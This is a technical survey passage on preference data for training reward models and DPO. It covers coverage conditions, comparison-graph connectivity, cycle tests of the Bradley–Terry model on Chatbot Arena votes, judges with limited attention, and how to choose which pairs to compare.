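Coverage describes how well the responses in the data represent those that a policy might produce. Song and colleagues assume that the compared responses come from the reference policy. Their global coverage condition requires a constant C such that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every policy and every response. A policy could always give the response that the reference policy is least likely to give, so C must be at least 1 divided by that response's reference probability. If that response has 100 tokens, each with probability ½, C must be at least about 10³⁰.

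DPO implies a reward of β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. If this reward has a mean squared error of ε on responses from the reference policy, global coverage with constant C guarantees that the trained policy's objective is within order C√ε of the best possible value. Song and colleagues show that without global coverage, a small ε does not guarantee that the trained policy is close to optimal.

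Their counterexample has three responses, the third of which has zero probability under the reference policy. The implied rewards of the first two are both too low by √ε, so their difference is right and the policy predicts every comparison correctly. But the probabilities of these two responses sum to only exp(−√ε/β), and the third gets the rest, which for √ε = 0.1 is 10% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1. Because the reference policy gives the third response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. The error is possible because the third response is never compared with the other two, so the comparisons again don't determine its reward relative to theirs.

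*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that if the reference policy gives a response zero probability, DPO training keeps it at zero. Both results can hold, because Song and colleagues consider every policy that fits the compared responses, while the objection is about the policy that training reaches. Language models rarely give any response a probability of exactly zero, so the divergence is more likely to be large than infinite.

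Reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty needs less coverage if the reward model's outputs are bounded. If they lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β, and the data only have to cover policies within that distance. The bound limits the damage from a wrong constant but doesn't determine the right one. The coverage condition can still be demanding, because the best policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to exp(2R/β), which for R = 2 is 55 at β = 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.1.

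Song and colleagues then added a KL penalty to DPO, estimated on responses from the current policy, which need no new labels. They tested this method, HyPO, on summarising Reddit posts, with three runs per setting, and measured each model's win rate using GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
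| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The results suggest that controlling the KL divergence helps, but the experiment did not vary coverage directly. HyPO's win rate was still below that of full reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

Global coverage also doesn't guarantee a good policy if the available policies can't represent the true rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which the data is unlimited and preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly. Depending on how often each pair appears, DPO can move the policy in the right direction, in the wrong direction or not at all. Song and colleagues avoid this case in their positive result by assuming that ε is small.

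### When coverage and connectivity differ

If both responses in every comparison are independent draws from the reference policy, coverage and connectivity are almost the same thing. The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, so with many comparisons λ2(L/n) is at least 2/C, where C is the smallest constant that satisfies global coverage. It is also at most m/(m − 1) times 2/C, by the cut bound for the least likely response.

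When someone chooses the pairs, coverage can be good even when connectivity is poor. If judges compare A with B and C with D equally often, each response appears in half of the comparisons. That is the best possible coverage for four responses, but λ2 is zero because no comparison links the two pairs. The coverage theorems do not apply because they assume that rewards are accurate up to one constant per prompt, which these comparisons can't ensure.

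The same gap can be harder to notice when responses share features. Suppose three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and judges compare only the first two. Those two feature vectors span the whole space, so a coverage condition based on the features themselves holds. But the comparisons determine only the difference between the two feature weights, and the third response's lead over the first equals the second weight, which remains unknown. A condition based on feature differences, like that of Zhu and colleagues, correctly fails here.

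A policy can perform well even when λ2 is tiny. A single rarely compared response makes λ2 small, but this has little effect on the policy if the response is poor and the training method keeps its probability low.

### Comparing the policy's own responses

A developer can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Suppose the reference policy gives a good response 1% of the time and otherwise gives a worse one whose reward is lower by 2. Only about 2% of random pairs from this policy contain both responses, so 2,000 pairs include about 40 informative comparisons. The estimated reward difference then has a standard error of about 0.49.

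If the developer instead trains the policy after 1,000 pairs, with β = 0.5 and a roughly correct first estimate, the good response's probability rises to 36%. The next 1,000 pairs contain about 460 informative comparisons, and the standard error for all 2,000 falls to about 0.14. The new comparisons also test the responses that training made more likely, including any that the first estimate overrated.

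Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse this process for DPO with linear features. In each round, the current policy generates pairs, a judge labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch. They prove that, in the worst case, any method restricted to pairs from the initial policy needs on the order of K/ε² comparisons to reach error ε, where K measures how poorly the initial policy may cover the best one. For DPO with new pairs in each round, they give a total on the order of K log(1/ε) comparisons.

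The error can't keep shrinking at this faster rate indefinitely. Even with only two responses, n comparisons leave a standard error of at least 2/√n in the estimated reward difference, whichever policy generated the comparisons. The lasting benefit is that the initial policy's poor coverage no longer limits later comparisons.

The analysis also assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the best policy belongs to the class being trained, and that its responses still vary in every feature direction. The first batch must also be large enough. If the good response had a reference probability of 0.01%, it would have an 82% chance of appearing in none of the first 1,000 pairs. If it lost its first few comparisons by chance, training would make it rarer still, so later batches would be less likely to correct the mistake.

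Drawing several responses to each prompt can provide more links per round. In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) sort the responses into ranked groups, for example by whether an answer is correct, and compare each response with all those in lower groups. Two or more groups are enough to connect all the sampled responses. If every answer is wrong, there are no comparisons, so the prompt contributes nothing to this part of the loss. A correct answer never loses to an incorrect one, so the outcome graph is not strongly connected, and the preference loss alone has no finite optimum when each response has a separate score. Liu and colleagues add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the reference policy.

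## Is a connected graph enough when the choice model is wrong?

A connected graph is enough to determine the scores only if one score per option explains every choice probability. If it doesn't, the fitted scores also depend on how often judges compare each pair, and more data will not remove this dependence. If we replace the Bradley–Terry model with a much weaker assumption about choices, some connected graphs leave the order of most pairs unknown even with unlimited data.

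### Checking the model around a cycle

Let h_ij = log(p_ij/(1 − p_ij)) be the log odds that i beats j. In the Bradley–Terry model, h_ij is u_i − u_j, so the log odds around any closed loop of compared pairs cancel out. For three options,

h_AB + h_BC + h_CA = (u_A − u_B) + (u_B − u_C) + (u_C − u_A) = 0.

Conversely, if the log odds on a connected graph sum to zero around every cycle, some set of scores reproduces all of them. Xing (2026) proves this in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* by giving one option a score of zero and setting every other option's score to the sum of the log odds along a path to it from the first. All paths to an option give the same sum, because going out along one and back along another makes a cycle, and the log odds around it sum to zero.

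Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and the better option wins 82% of the time in every pair, which is a log odds of 1.5. No scores fit all three pairs, because if A scored 1.5 above B and B scored 1.5 above C, A would score 3 above C and win 95% of the time. The log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 1.5 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 1.5, but they would have to sum to zero for scores to fit.

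This check works only if the graph has a cycle. A connected graph with m options and e compared pairs has e − (m − 1) independent cycles, and a tree, such as a star or a path, has none. If judges compare only A with B and B with C, scores of 3 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C fit perfectly, and the model wrongly predicts that A beats C 95% of the time. If judges compare only A with each of the others, B and C get equal scores, although B actually beats C 82% of the time. The comparisons can't reveal the mistake in either case.

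Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove the same for comparisons in which a judge reports how much better one option is. On a tree, their test statistic is always zero. When they discuss this result, they mention only inconsistent triangles, but a longer loop can also reveal a violation.

A design can therefore estimate scores well but provide no way to check them. The star is an example, with one of the lowest errors when the model is correct. The two groups of five options joined by one pair have 21 − 9 = 12 independent cycles, all inside the groups. The linking pair belongs to no cycle, so the comparisons that place one group relative to the other are the only ones that cannot be checked against the rest.

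### The part that scores can express

When the log odds don't fit any scores, we can still measure how far they are from doing so. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, choose the scores s that minimise

Σ n_ij (h_ij − (s_i − s_j))²,

with the sum running once over each compared pair. The differences s_i − s_j are the part of the log odds that scores can express, and what remains is the cyclic part. This is the Hodge decomposition. The two parts are orthogonal, which means that their weighted sums of squares add up to the weighted sum of squares of the log odds.

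For three options that judges compare equally often, the cyclic part for each pair is one third of the sum around the loop. The example with 82% wins splits as follows:

| Pair | Log odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C over A | −1.5 | −2 | 0.5 |

The scores are 1, 0 and −1, and the cyclic part accounts for 0.75 of the total sum of squares of 6.75, or 11%.

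Here every majority agrees with the scores, even though the cyclic part isn't zero. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, use a similar example to distinguish a cyclic part from a cycle of preferences. If we keep the score part in the table and increase the cyclic part, A keeps beating C until the cyclic part reaches 2. Above 2, the majorities form a loop in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

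The cyclic part can also arise without noise. Suppose a third of judges rank the options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The score part is zero, so the fitted scores are all equal.

Jiang and colleagues split the cyclic part further, into a component from inconsistent triangles and one they call harmonic, which comes from longer loops that triangles don't fill in. If four options are arranged in a ring and judges compare only neighbours, there are no triangles, so any inconsistency is harmonic. Jiang and colleagues suggest that if triangles account for most of the inconsistency, the order of closely ranked options is unreliable but the broad ranking may still be sound. People's overall preferences might form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas,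 and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly everyone prefers the second group to the first.

### How the choice of pairs changes the fit

Developers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model without checking the cycles. If a pair has true probability p and fitted probability q, its expected log loss is a term that depends only on p, plus the KL divergence

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

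which is zero only if q = p. Pukdee and colleagues use this to show that, with unlimited data, fitting the model means choosing the scores that minimise

Σ (n_ij/n) D(p_ij, q_ij).

If some scores reproduce every probability, all the terms can be zero and the weights n_ij/n make no difference. Otherwise, the fit has to accept errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and it gives more weight to the pairs that judges compare more often.

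In an example from Xing, this changes the ranking. A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The log odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0, and every majority agrees with the order A, B, C. The table shows the scores fitted to unlimited data from five designs, with C's score set to zero.

| Comparisons | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0 | B, A, C |
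| A with B twice as often as each other pair | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Only A with B and A with C | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | A, then B and C tied |
| Only A with B and B with C | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Only A with C and B with C | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 | B, A, C |

When every pair is compared equally often, the model ranks B first, although A beats B. The MLE matches expected wins to actual wins, so the model ranks options by their share of wins. B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, because B's frequent wins over C outweigh its losses to A. The last three designs are trees, so the model fits the comparisons in each one perfectly, yet it gives three different rankings.

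Xing's example uses log odds of ε, ε and 5ε. When ε is small, the fitted scores are about 8ε/3, 10ε/3 and 0, and the Hodge decomposition gives exactly these values. In general, if all the log odds are close to zero, the Bradley–Terry fit is approximately L†g, where L† is the pseudo-inverse of the Laplacian and entry i of g is Σ_j n_ij h_ij.

With larger log odds, the Bradley–Terry fit and the Hodge scores can disagree even about the ranking. At ε = 0.4, B leads A by 0.27 in the Hodge scores and by 0.12 in the Bradley–Terry fit. Once ε exceeds about 0.63, the fit puts A first while the Hodge scores still put B first, because B can't win more than 100% of its comparisons with C. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) makes the general point that comparing every pair equally often recovers the score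 part when judges report numerical differences, but not when they report only wins and losses.

A developer can guarantee that scores exist by drawing the preferred and rejected responses independently, for example from a "good" and a "bad" generator. Pukdee and colleagues used independent draws in their experiments. But these scores describe the generators, so they reflect people's preferences only if the generators do.

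### Judges with limited attention

One reason for inconsistent log odds is that judges may examine some pairs more carefully than others. Xing models this with the equation

h_ij = b_ij + a_ij (u_i − u_j).

Here u_i is the reward that a judge would give option i after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier a_ij, which can't be negative, measures how much of the difference judges notice. The default b_ij covers influences such as presentation order or a preference for a familiar format.

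The equation is motivated by the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of gathering information. If each unit of information costs κ, then under the best choice rule the log odds of choosing one option over the other equal a default value plus the difference in payoffs divided by κ, so a is 1/κ. Xing treats the equation as a simplified model and doesn't claim that the theory implies it in general.

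In the example above, the true rewards of A, B and C could be 2, 1 and 0, with no defaults and with attention multipliers of 0.4 for the pair A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 2.0 for B and C. A might be a long technical answer that is hard to check, while B and C are short and easy to compare. A is twice as far above C as B is, but judges notice the difference between B and C much more easily.

An even split of votes can therefore mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that judges overlook. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing argues that this matters most for safety, because a fluent but subtly misleading response may look as good as an honest one.

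Limited attention doesn't always produce a cyclic part. If a_ij equals the same constant a for every pair and there are no defaults, the fitted scores are a·u_i, a constant multiple of the true rewards, and the ranking is correct. If judges also give each response a bonus c_i for its format, then b_ij = c_i − c_j, and the log odds still sum to zero around every cycle. The fitted scores become a·u_i + c_i, which can rank a well-formatted response above a better one. Passing the cycle check doesn't show that the scores measure what the developer wants.

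### More choices cannot separate reward from attention

A different estimator would not solve this problem. For any rewards v_i and any attention multipliers, setting

b_ij = h_ij − a_ij (v_i − v_j)

reproduces every choice probability. Without a restriction on the defaults, the comparisons therefore say nothing about the rewards.

Ruling out defaults helps only partly, because any rewards that agree with the majority in every compared pair still fit perfectly, with a_ij = h_ij/(v_i − v_j). In the example, the rewards (2, 1, 0), (2, 1.9, 0) and (100, 1, 0) all fit. An even split fits any difference in reward, because a_ij can be zero.

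If there are no defaults, the order of two options is fixed only when a chain of majority wins leads from one to the other. Comparing A with B and B with C is enough to put A above C. But if judges compare only A with C and B with C, we learn only that both are better than C. The graph is connected, and the Bradley–Terry model gives B a score 1.6 higher than A's, but under Xing's model either order could be true.

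Low attention also makes each comparison less informative. If we know a and b, one comparison gives a²p(1 − p) of Fisher information about the difference in reward, instead of p(1 − p). Near an even split, finding out which option is better therefore takes roughly 25 times as many comparisons at a = 0.2 as at a = 1. Two groups of options can have many comparisons between them in the Laplacian and still be weakly linked in practice if judges pay little attention to those pairs.

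Other measurements could help separate attention from reward. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people, who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A choice gave a fair amount of information about which bar was closer but almost none about the size of the difference. Response times gave some information about the size, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the differences were largest. The effect of a given difference on the log odds varied sixfold between people. The task was perceptual and had correct answers, so these results may not hold when people judge responses from language models.

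### A small cyclic part in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing also tested whether any scores can explain votes from Chatbot Arena. The data set contains 57,477 comparisons among 64 language models. Xing removed ties, which made up 31% of the votes, kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, and took the largest connected component. This left 32 models, 74 of their 496 possible pairs, and 15,001 votes. The graph has 74 − (32 − 1) = 43 independent cycles.

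The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the weighted sum of squares of the log odds. Chance alone would produce some cyclic part, so Xing fitted the Bradley–Terry model and simulated new votes from it 2,000 times, with the same number of votes for each pair as in the real data. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and exceeded 3.5% in 5% of them, and the p-value for the observed share was 0.008. A likelihood-ratio test gave a similar result, with a statistic of 70.6, where about 43 would be expected by chance, and a p-value of 0.007.

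The votes are therefore unlikely to come from a single set of scores, but the misfit is small. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed vote shares. When the log odds are small, the predicted loss in nats is one eighth of the weighted average of the squared cyclic part, which comes to 0.0038 bits here. Xing estimates that the true loss is about 0.0013 bits after a rough correction for sampling noise. An error of about two percentage points in the winning probability of an evenly matched pair would cause a loss of this size.

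The result also depends somewhat on how the votes are handled. It remained significant when Xing required at least 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or at least 200 (p = 0.008). Counting each tie as half a win for both models raised the p-value to 0.06, and also including rarely compared pairs removed the significance. No single triangle stood out after accounting for the number Xing examined, so the evidence comes from the cycles as a whole.

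The test doesn't show that limited attention caused the misfit. As Xing notes, the votes pool many prompts and many people, and pooling can create a cyclic part even if everyone is fully attentive. Suppose A leads B by 3 and B equals C on half the prompts, while A equals B and B leads C by 3 on the other half. Scores fit perfectly within each half. But in the pooled votes, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73%, and A beats C 95%. The log odds from A to B and from B to C sum to 1.95, but the log odds from A to C are 3.

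An analyst needs more information about each comparison to distinguish between such explanations. Okahara and colleagues propose a model that separates out the part of the log odds explained by recorded attributes of the pair and divides the rest into a score part and a cyclic part. They applied it to dominance contests between animals. For language models, fitting each type of prompt separately would show whether the cyclic part shrinks when the prompts are more alike. The Arena analysis also covers only the pairs the platform chose to sample often, so it can't show how well scores would predict the other 422 pairs.

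### Assuming only an order

If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, one could make a weaker assumption, such as strong stochastic transitivity. This requires only that the options have an order in which, whenever i ranks above j and j above k, i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition, and so does the earlier example in which the better option always has an 82% chance of winning.

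The weaker assumption limits what we can learn about pairs that judges never compare. Suppose A ranks first, and beats B 90% of the time and C 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives C an 86% chance of beating B. Under strong stochastic transitivity, C must still rank above B, but its chance of beating B could be anything from 50% to 90%. If A instead beats both B and C 82% of the time, we can't tell which of the two ranks higher.

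Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, show how large this problem can be. Their measure of error is the average squared error in the winning probabilities over all pairs, including those that judges never compare. Suppose that the graph contains a set of s options with no comparisons between them. These options could occupy neighbouring places in the ranking, in either of two opposite orders, without changing the results of any compared pair. If the better option always wins, the two possibilities give opposite predictions for every pair in the set, so even with unlimited data no method can guarantee an error below

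s(s − 1)/(4m²).

If two separate sets of options, with s and t members, have no comparisons between them, a similar argument gives a lower bound of st/(4m²). The two possibilities are that the whole first set ranks just above the second or just below it.

These bounds depend on the largest gaps in the graph, not on λ2. If the average number of opponents per option stays fixed, s grows in proportion to m, so the bound doesn't shrink as options are added. The next table gives the larger of the two bounds for 100 options. For comparison, predicting 50% for every pair would give an error of about 0.25 when the better option always wins. The last column, explained below, gives the average of 1/√d over all options, where d is an option's number of opponents.

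| Graph | Connected? | Lower bound on error | Average of 1/√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | Yes | 0 | 0.10 |
| Star | Yes | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Path | Yes | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Complete bipartite graph, 50 options on each side | Yes | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Two groups of 50 joined by one pair | Yes | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Two separate groups of 50 | No | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The star and the complete bipartite graph are among the best designs for the Bradley–Terry model. Without that model, the star can be almost as bad as guessing, because judges compare 99 of the 100 options only with the central one. When judges compare all pairs, or a random selection of them, the weaker assumption adds little error. Pananjady and colleagues note that the best possible error is then within logarithmic factors of the error for models with scores.

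### Random positions in the graph

The bounds describe the worst arrangement of options on the graph. On a path, the worst case for a method that assumes only that the options have an order is when good and bad options alternate. Every comparison is then between a good option and a bad one, so the results give no information about the order of the good options. If the options lay along the path in order of quality, the same number of comparisons would reveal the whole ranking.

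An experimenter can avoid a systematically bad arrangement by assigning the options to positions in the graph at random. Each option's opponents are then a random sample of the others, so its share of wins estimates how often it would beat a randomly chosen option. With d opponents, the typical error of this estimate is of order 1/√d.

Pananjady and colleagues rank the options by their shares of wins and then estimate the winning probabilities. If the better option wins with the same probability in every pair, the expected error is at most a constant times the average of 1/√d. They prove the same bound under strong stochastic transitivity for a method that uses two independent random assignments. In their simulations, one assignment worked about as well as two.

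Under random assignment, the graph doesn't have to be connected. Two separate groups of 50 have the same average of 1/√d as two joined groups, and the error tends to zero as the groups grow. Each group is a random sample of the options, so an option that wins 80% of its comparisons in one group is probably about as good as one that wins 80% in the other.

Random assignment doesn't help if most options have very few opponents. If judges compare each pair only once on a star, path or cycle, the error of any method stays above a positive constant, however many options there are. A large total number of compared pairs isn't enough either. If half of m options form a complete graph and the rest form a path attached to it, the number of compared pairs grows as m², but options on the path have at most two opponents. For 100 options, the average of 1/√d is 0.43, where d is an option's number of opponents.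 Pananjady and colleagues also list the hypercube as a poor design, although its error bound does fall slowly, in proportion to 1/√(log m).

The guarantee holds on average over the possible assignments, so it can fail for a particular one. It also requires someone to assign options to positions, which is not possible on a leaderboard where models join and leave at different times.

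## Which pairs should be compared?

The best pairs to compare depend on which errors matter. If every score matters and nobody yet knows which options are good, each option should get about the same number of comparisons, against several opponents from all parts of the graph. Once some results are in, new comparisons are most useful for pairs whose order is still uncertain and affects a decision, as long as judges can tell them apart.

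### Three measures of a design

When all scores are equal, larger non-zero eigenvalues of L mean smaller errors. They sum to 2n in every design with n comparisons, so the choice of pairs only changes how that total is divided among them. Statisticians use three main criteria to compare designs:

- An E-optimal design has the largest possible λ2. This limits the error in the worst direction, such as one group of options against the rest.
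- An A-optimal design has the smallest possible trace of L†. This minimises the total squared error, and so the average effective resistance over all pairs.
- A D-optimal design has the largest possible product of the non-zero eigenvalues. This minimises the volume of the confidence region for the scores, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the product.

The product also equals m times the number of the graph's spanning trees, which are the sets of m − 1 comparisons that connect all m options.

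Comparing every pair equally often makes all the non-zero eigenvalues equal, which is best by all three criteria, but the ranking of other designs can depend on the criterion.

The criteria also give different values to an extra comparison between i and j. If v is a unit eigenvector for λ2, the comparison raises λ2 by at most (v_i − v_j)². It multiplies the product of the eigenvalues by 1 + R_ij, where R_ij is the effective resistance before the comparison. It lowers the trace by Σ_k x_k²/(1 + R_ij), where x_k is the voltage at option k, centred on zero, when one ampere flows from i to j. When comparisons are added one at a time, the best next choice under the D-criterion is therefore always the pair with the highest resistance, which is the pair whose difference is least certain.

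### The greedy eigenvector rule

Maximising λ2 is a convex problem if the number of comparisons per pair can be a fraction, but it is NP-hard for whole numbers, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Osting and colleagues therefore use a greedy rule from earlier work on graphs:

1. Compute the eigenvector v for λ2.
2. Find the pair with the largest (v_i − v_j)².
3. Add one comparison between these two options, and repeat until the budget runs out.

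The rule works because a new comparison between i and j adds (x_i − x_j)² to x'Lx. The current eigenvector gives the lowest value of x'Lx for its length, and the rule raises that value as much as possible. Another vector may then give a lower value, so (v_i − v_j)² is only an upper limit on the gain.

When four options form a path, with one comparison between each pair of neighbours, the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. The eigenvector for 0.59 is (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65). The table shows the effect of each possible fourth comparison, leaving out mirror images.

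| Added comparison | (v_i − v_j)² | New λ2 | New trace of L† | Spanning trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.59 | 2.50 | 1 |
| 1 with 4 | 1.71 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 4 |
| 1 with 3 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 3 |
| 2 with 3 again | 0.29 | 0.76 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 with 2 again | 0.15 | 0.66 | 2.13 | 2 |

The rule picks options 1 and 4, which turns the path into a cycle. This is also the best choice by the other two criteria.

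The cycle has the eigenvalue 2 twice, and one extra comparison can remove only one of these two weak directions, so λ2 stays at 2 whichever pair is compared next. Comparing 1 with 3 still improves the graph, lowering the trace from 1.25 to 1 and doubling the number of spanning trees from 4 to 8. Comparing 2 with 4 as well then completes the graph and raises λ2 to 4. A greedy rule based on λ2 alone therefore gives little guidance partway through such a sequence, and Osting and colleagues note that it fails to find some small graphs with the highest possible λ2.

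### Movies and football

Osting and colleagues applied the rule to Yahoo movie ratings. They kept 2,367 movies with at least ten reviews and treated two ratings by the same user as a comparison of the two movies. This gave 8.3 million comparisons covering 67% of all pairs, but λ2 was only 154, compared with an upper limit of about 7,000 for that many comparisons.

Adding 416 comparisons chosen by the greedy rule raised λ2 to 298, and another 416 raised it to 333. The 832 new comparisons were 0.01% of the total. The same number of random comparisons left λ2 at 154.

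The paper attributes most of the gain to new links between two weakly connected parts of the graph. But it reports that the best single comparison raised λ2 by about 1, which is possible only if one or two movies make up at least half of the eigenvector's squared length. A link between two large groups would have raised λ2 by far less. So some of the gain must have come from rarely compared movies, and the accuracy of most other movies' scores probably changed very little.

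The football schedules show how much the choice of criterion matters. In the 2011–12 season, the 119 teams in the top college subdivision played 693 games against each other. The next table compares their schedule with random schedules and with one that the greedy rule built from scratch. The last two columns give the trace of L† and the geometric mean of the non-zero eigenvalues (a rescaled form of the D-criterion), both converted from the paper's figures.

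| Schedule | λ2 | Trace of L† | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1.7 | 12.4 | 10.9 |
| Random, average of 1,000 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| Greedy | 7.1 | 10.9 | 11.3 |

The greedy schedule has four times the λ2 of the actual one, but it would reduce the average squared error by only about 12%. No schedule with 693 games could reduce it by more than 19%, because the trace is at least (m − 1)²/(2n), or 10.05. The actual schedule is slightly better than a random one by the D-criterion, probably because a random schedule gives some teams very few games. The greedy schedule does best by all three criteria, which is consistent with Osting and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of criterion has little effect on which schedule is best, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the criterion.

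They also simulated doubling the number of games. They drew true scores with a standard deviation of 1 and generated noisy score differences for the actual schedule. (The paper gives the noise variance as 5, but its results match a standard deviation of 5.) They then added 693 games, chosen either by the greedy rule or at random. The distance between the estimated and true scores fell by 34% with the greedy games and by 23% with the random ones. The share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 35% to 27% with the greedy games and to 30% with the random ones.

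The rule does not use the results, because the information in a numerical score difference does not depend on its outcome. A league can therefore publish the whole schedule before the season starts and play the games in any order. If only wins and losses are recorded, the Fisher information depends on the unknown scores, so a fixed schedule must rely on a guess about them.

### Many pairs, one hub or a few opponents each

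The complete graph, the star and the constant-degree expander all have errors of the same order. The next table shows how they differ in other ways for 100 options. The expander in the table is a random graph in which each option has six opponents.

| | Complete graph | Star | Random graph, six opponents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different pairs | 4,950 | 99 | 300 |
| λ2(L/n) | 0.020 | 0.010 | about 0.006 |
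| Average squared error, relative to the complete graph | 1 | 2.0 | about 1.2 |
| Share of comparisons involving the busiest option | 2% | 100% | 2% |

The star has a higher λ2 than the random graph but a larger average error. This is because the star's comparisons constrain nearly every direction of error equally weakly, while the random graph has only a few weakly constrained directions.

A collector with 1,000 comparisons can't use the complete graph, which needs at least 4,950. For this reason, Shah and colleagues recommend a sparse expander when the budget is small. Raising the number of opponents per item from six to ten would bring the average error to within about 10% of the complete graph's, with 500 pairs.

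The star uses the fewest pairs, but every pair includes its central option. If that option becomes unavailable, the design allows no new comparisons. If it wins 95% of its comparisons, every standard error is 2.3 times as high as it would be if the option won half of them. The centre should therefore be an option of middling quality, which is hard to identify before anyone has compared the options. In the random graph, an exceptionally good option affects only six of the 300 pairs.

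### Choosing from more than two options

Judges can also see several options at once and choose the best. In the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model, they choose option i with probability exp(u_i) divided by the sum of exp(u_j) over the options shown.

Each task then covers a set of k options instead of a pair, so the graph becomes a hypergraph. Shah and colleagues define its Laplacian by giving each task the matrix kI − 11' on the options shown, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a vector of ones, and averaging over tasks. For a vector x, this matrix gives

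k Σ x_i² − (Σ x_i)² = Σ (x_i − x_j)²,

where the last sum runs over all pairs in the set. One choice from four options therefore enters the Laplacian like six ordinary comparisons, one for each pair. The options must still form a connected whole, but fewer tasks are enough to connect them. For 100 options, 33 choices from four can do it, compared with 99 choices from two.

A choice from four options contains less information than the six pairwise comparisons among them. If all k options are equally good, the Fisher information matrix of one choice is (kI − 11')/k², so each pair has a weight of 1/k². When the sets are spread evenly over the options, one choice from k gives as much information as 2(k − 1)/k ordinary comparisons, which is 1.5 for four options, 1.7 for seven, and always less than 2. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' result that larger sets change only the constant in the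 error bound, which remains of order m²/n for the best designs.

Judges provide much more information if they rank all the options in the set. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. Under this model, a ranking of four equally good options provides as much information as 3.8 ordinary comparisons, and a ranking of seven provides as much as 8.8. An analyst who treats the ranking of seven as 21 independent comparisons will therefore report standard errors that are too small.

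Reading four responses takes about twice as long as reading two, so asking only for the best of four may be less efficient than asking for two separate comparisons. A full ranking is more likely to be worth the extra reading. But these figures hold only if judges are as careful with seven options as with two. Shah and colleagues cite research that recommends showing people no more than seven options, and they expect judgements to become noisier as the set grows.

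### Choosing pairs with the help of earlier answers

For a reward model with features, a collector can use the answers so far to estimate which pair would be most informative. Let F be the Fisher information matrix for the feature weights, z the feature difference of a candidate pair, and p the predicted probability that the first response wins. Labelling the pair multiplies the determinant of F by

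1 + p(1 − p) z'F⁻¹z.

The term z'F⁻¹z is the variance of the predicted reward difference. The D-criterion therefore favours pairs whose reward difference is uncertain but whose winner isn't too easy to predict.

Shen and colleagues apply this criterion to the last layer of a neural reward model. They estimate p from the current model, choose a batch of pairs, collect the labels and retrain. Finding the best batch would mean checking too many combinations, so they start with all the candidate pairs, calculate how sensitive the determinant is to each pair's weight, and keep the pairs with the highest values.

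Simpler rules consider only part of the formula. Choosing pairs with p closest to 0.5 can select two nearly identical responses, for which z is close to zero and the answer gives almost no information. Choosing pairs with the largest predicted reward difference finds responses that seem very good, but the results of those comparisons are predictable. A third rule maximises the spread of the feature differences and ignores p. Shen and colleagues tested eight rules on two data sets with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and report that two rules from classical experimental design performed best and most consistently.

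Features also change which reward gap is most informative. When each option has its own score, an even comparison is the most informative. But suppose that reward equals the number of correct facts in a response, and the developer wants to estimate the weight on facts. A comparison between responses that differ by s facts gives s²p(1 − p) of information about this weight, where p is the probability that the better response wins. That is 0.20 for one fact, 0.42 for two, 0.41 for three and 0.17 for five. The information peaks at a gap of 2.4 facts, where the better response wins 92% of the time. This advantage of moderate gaps depends on each extra fact adding the same amount of reward.

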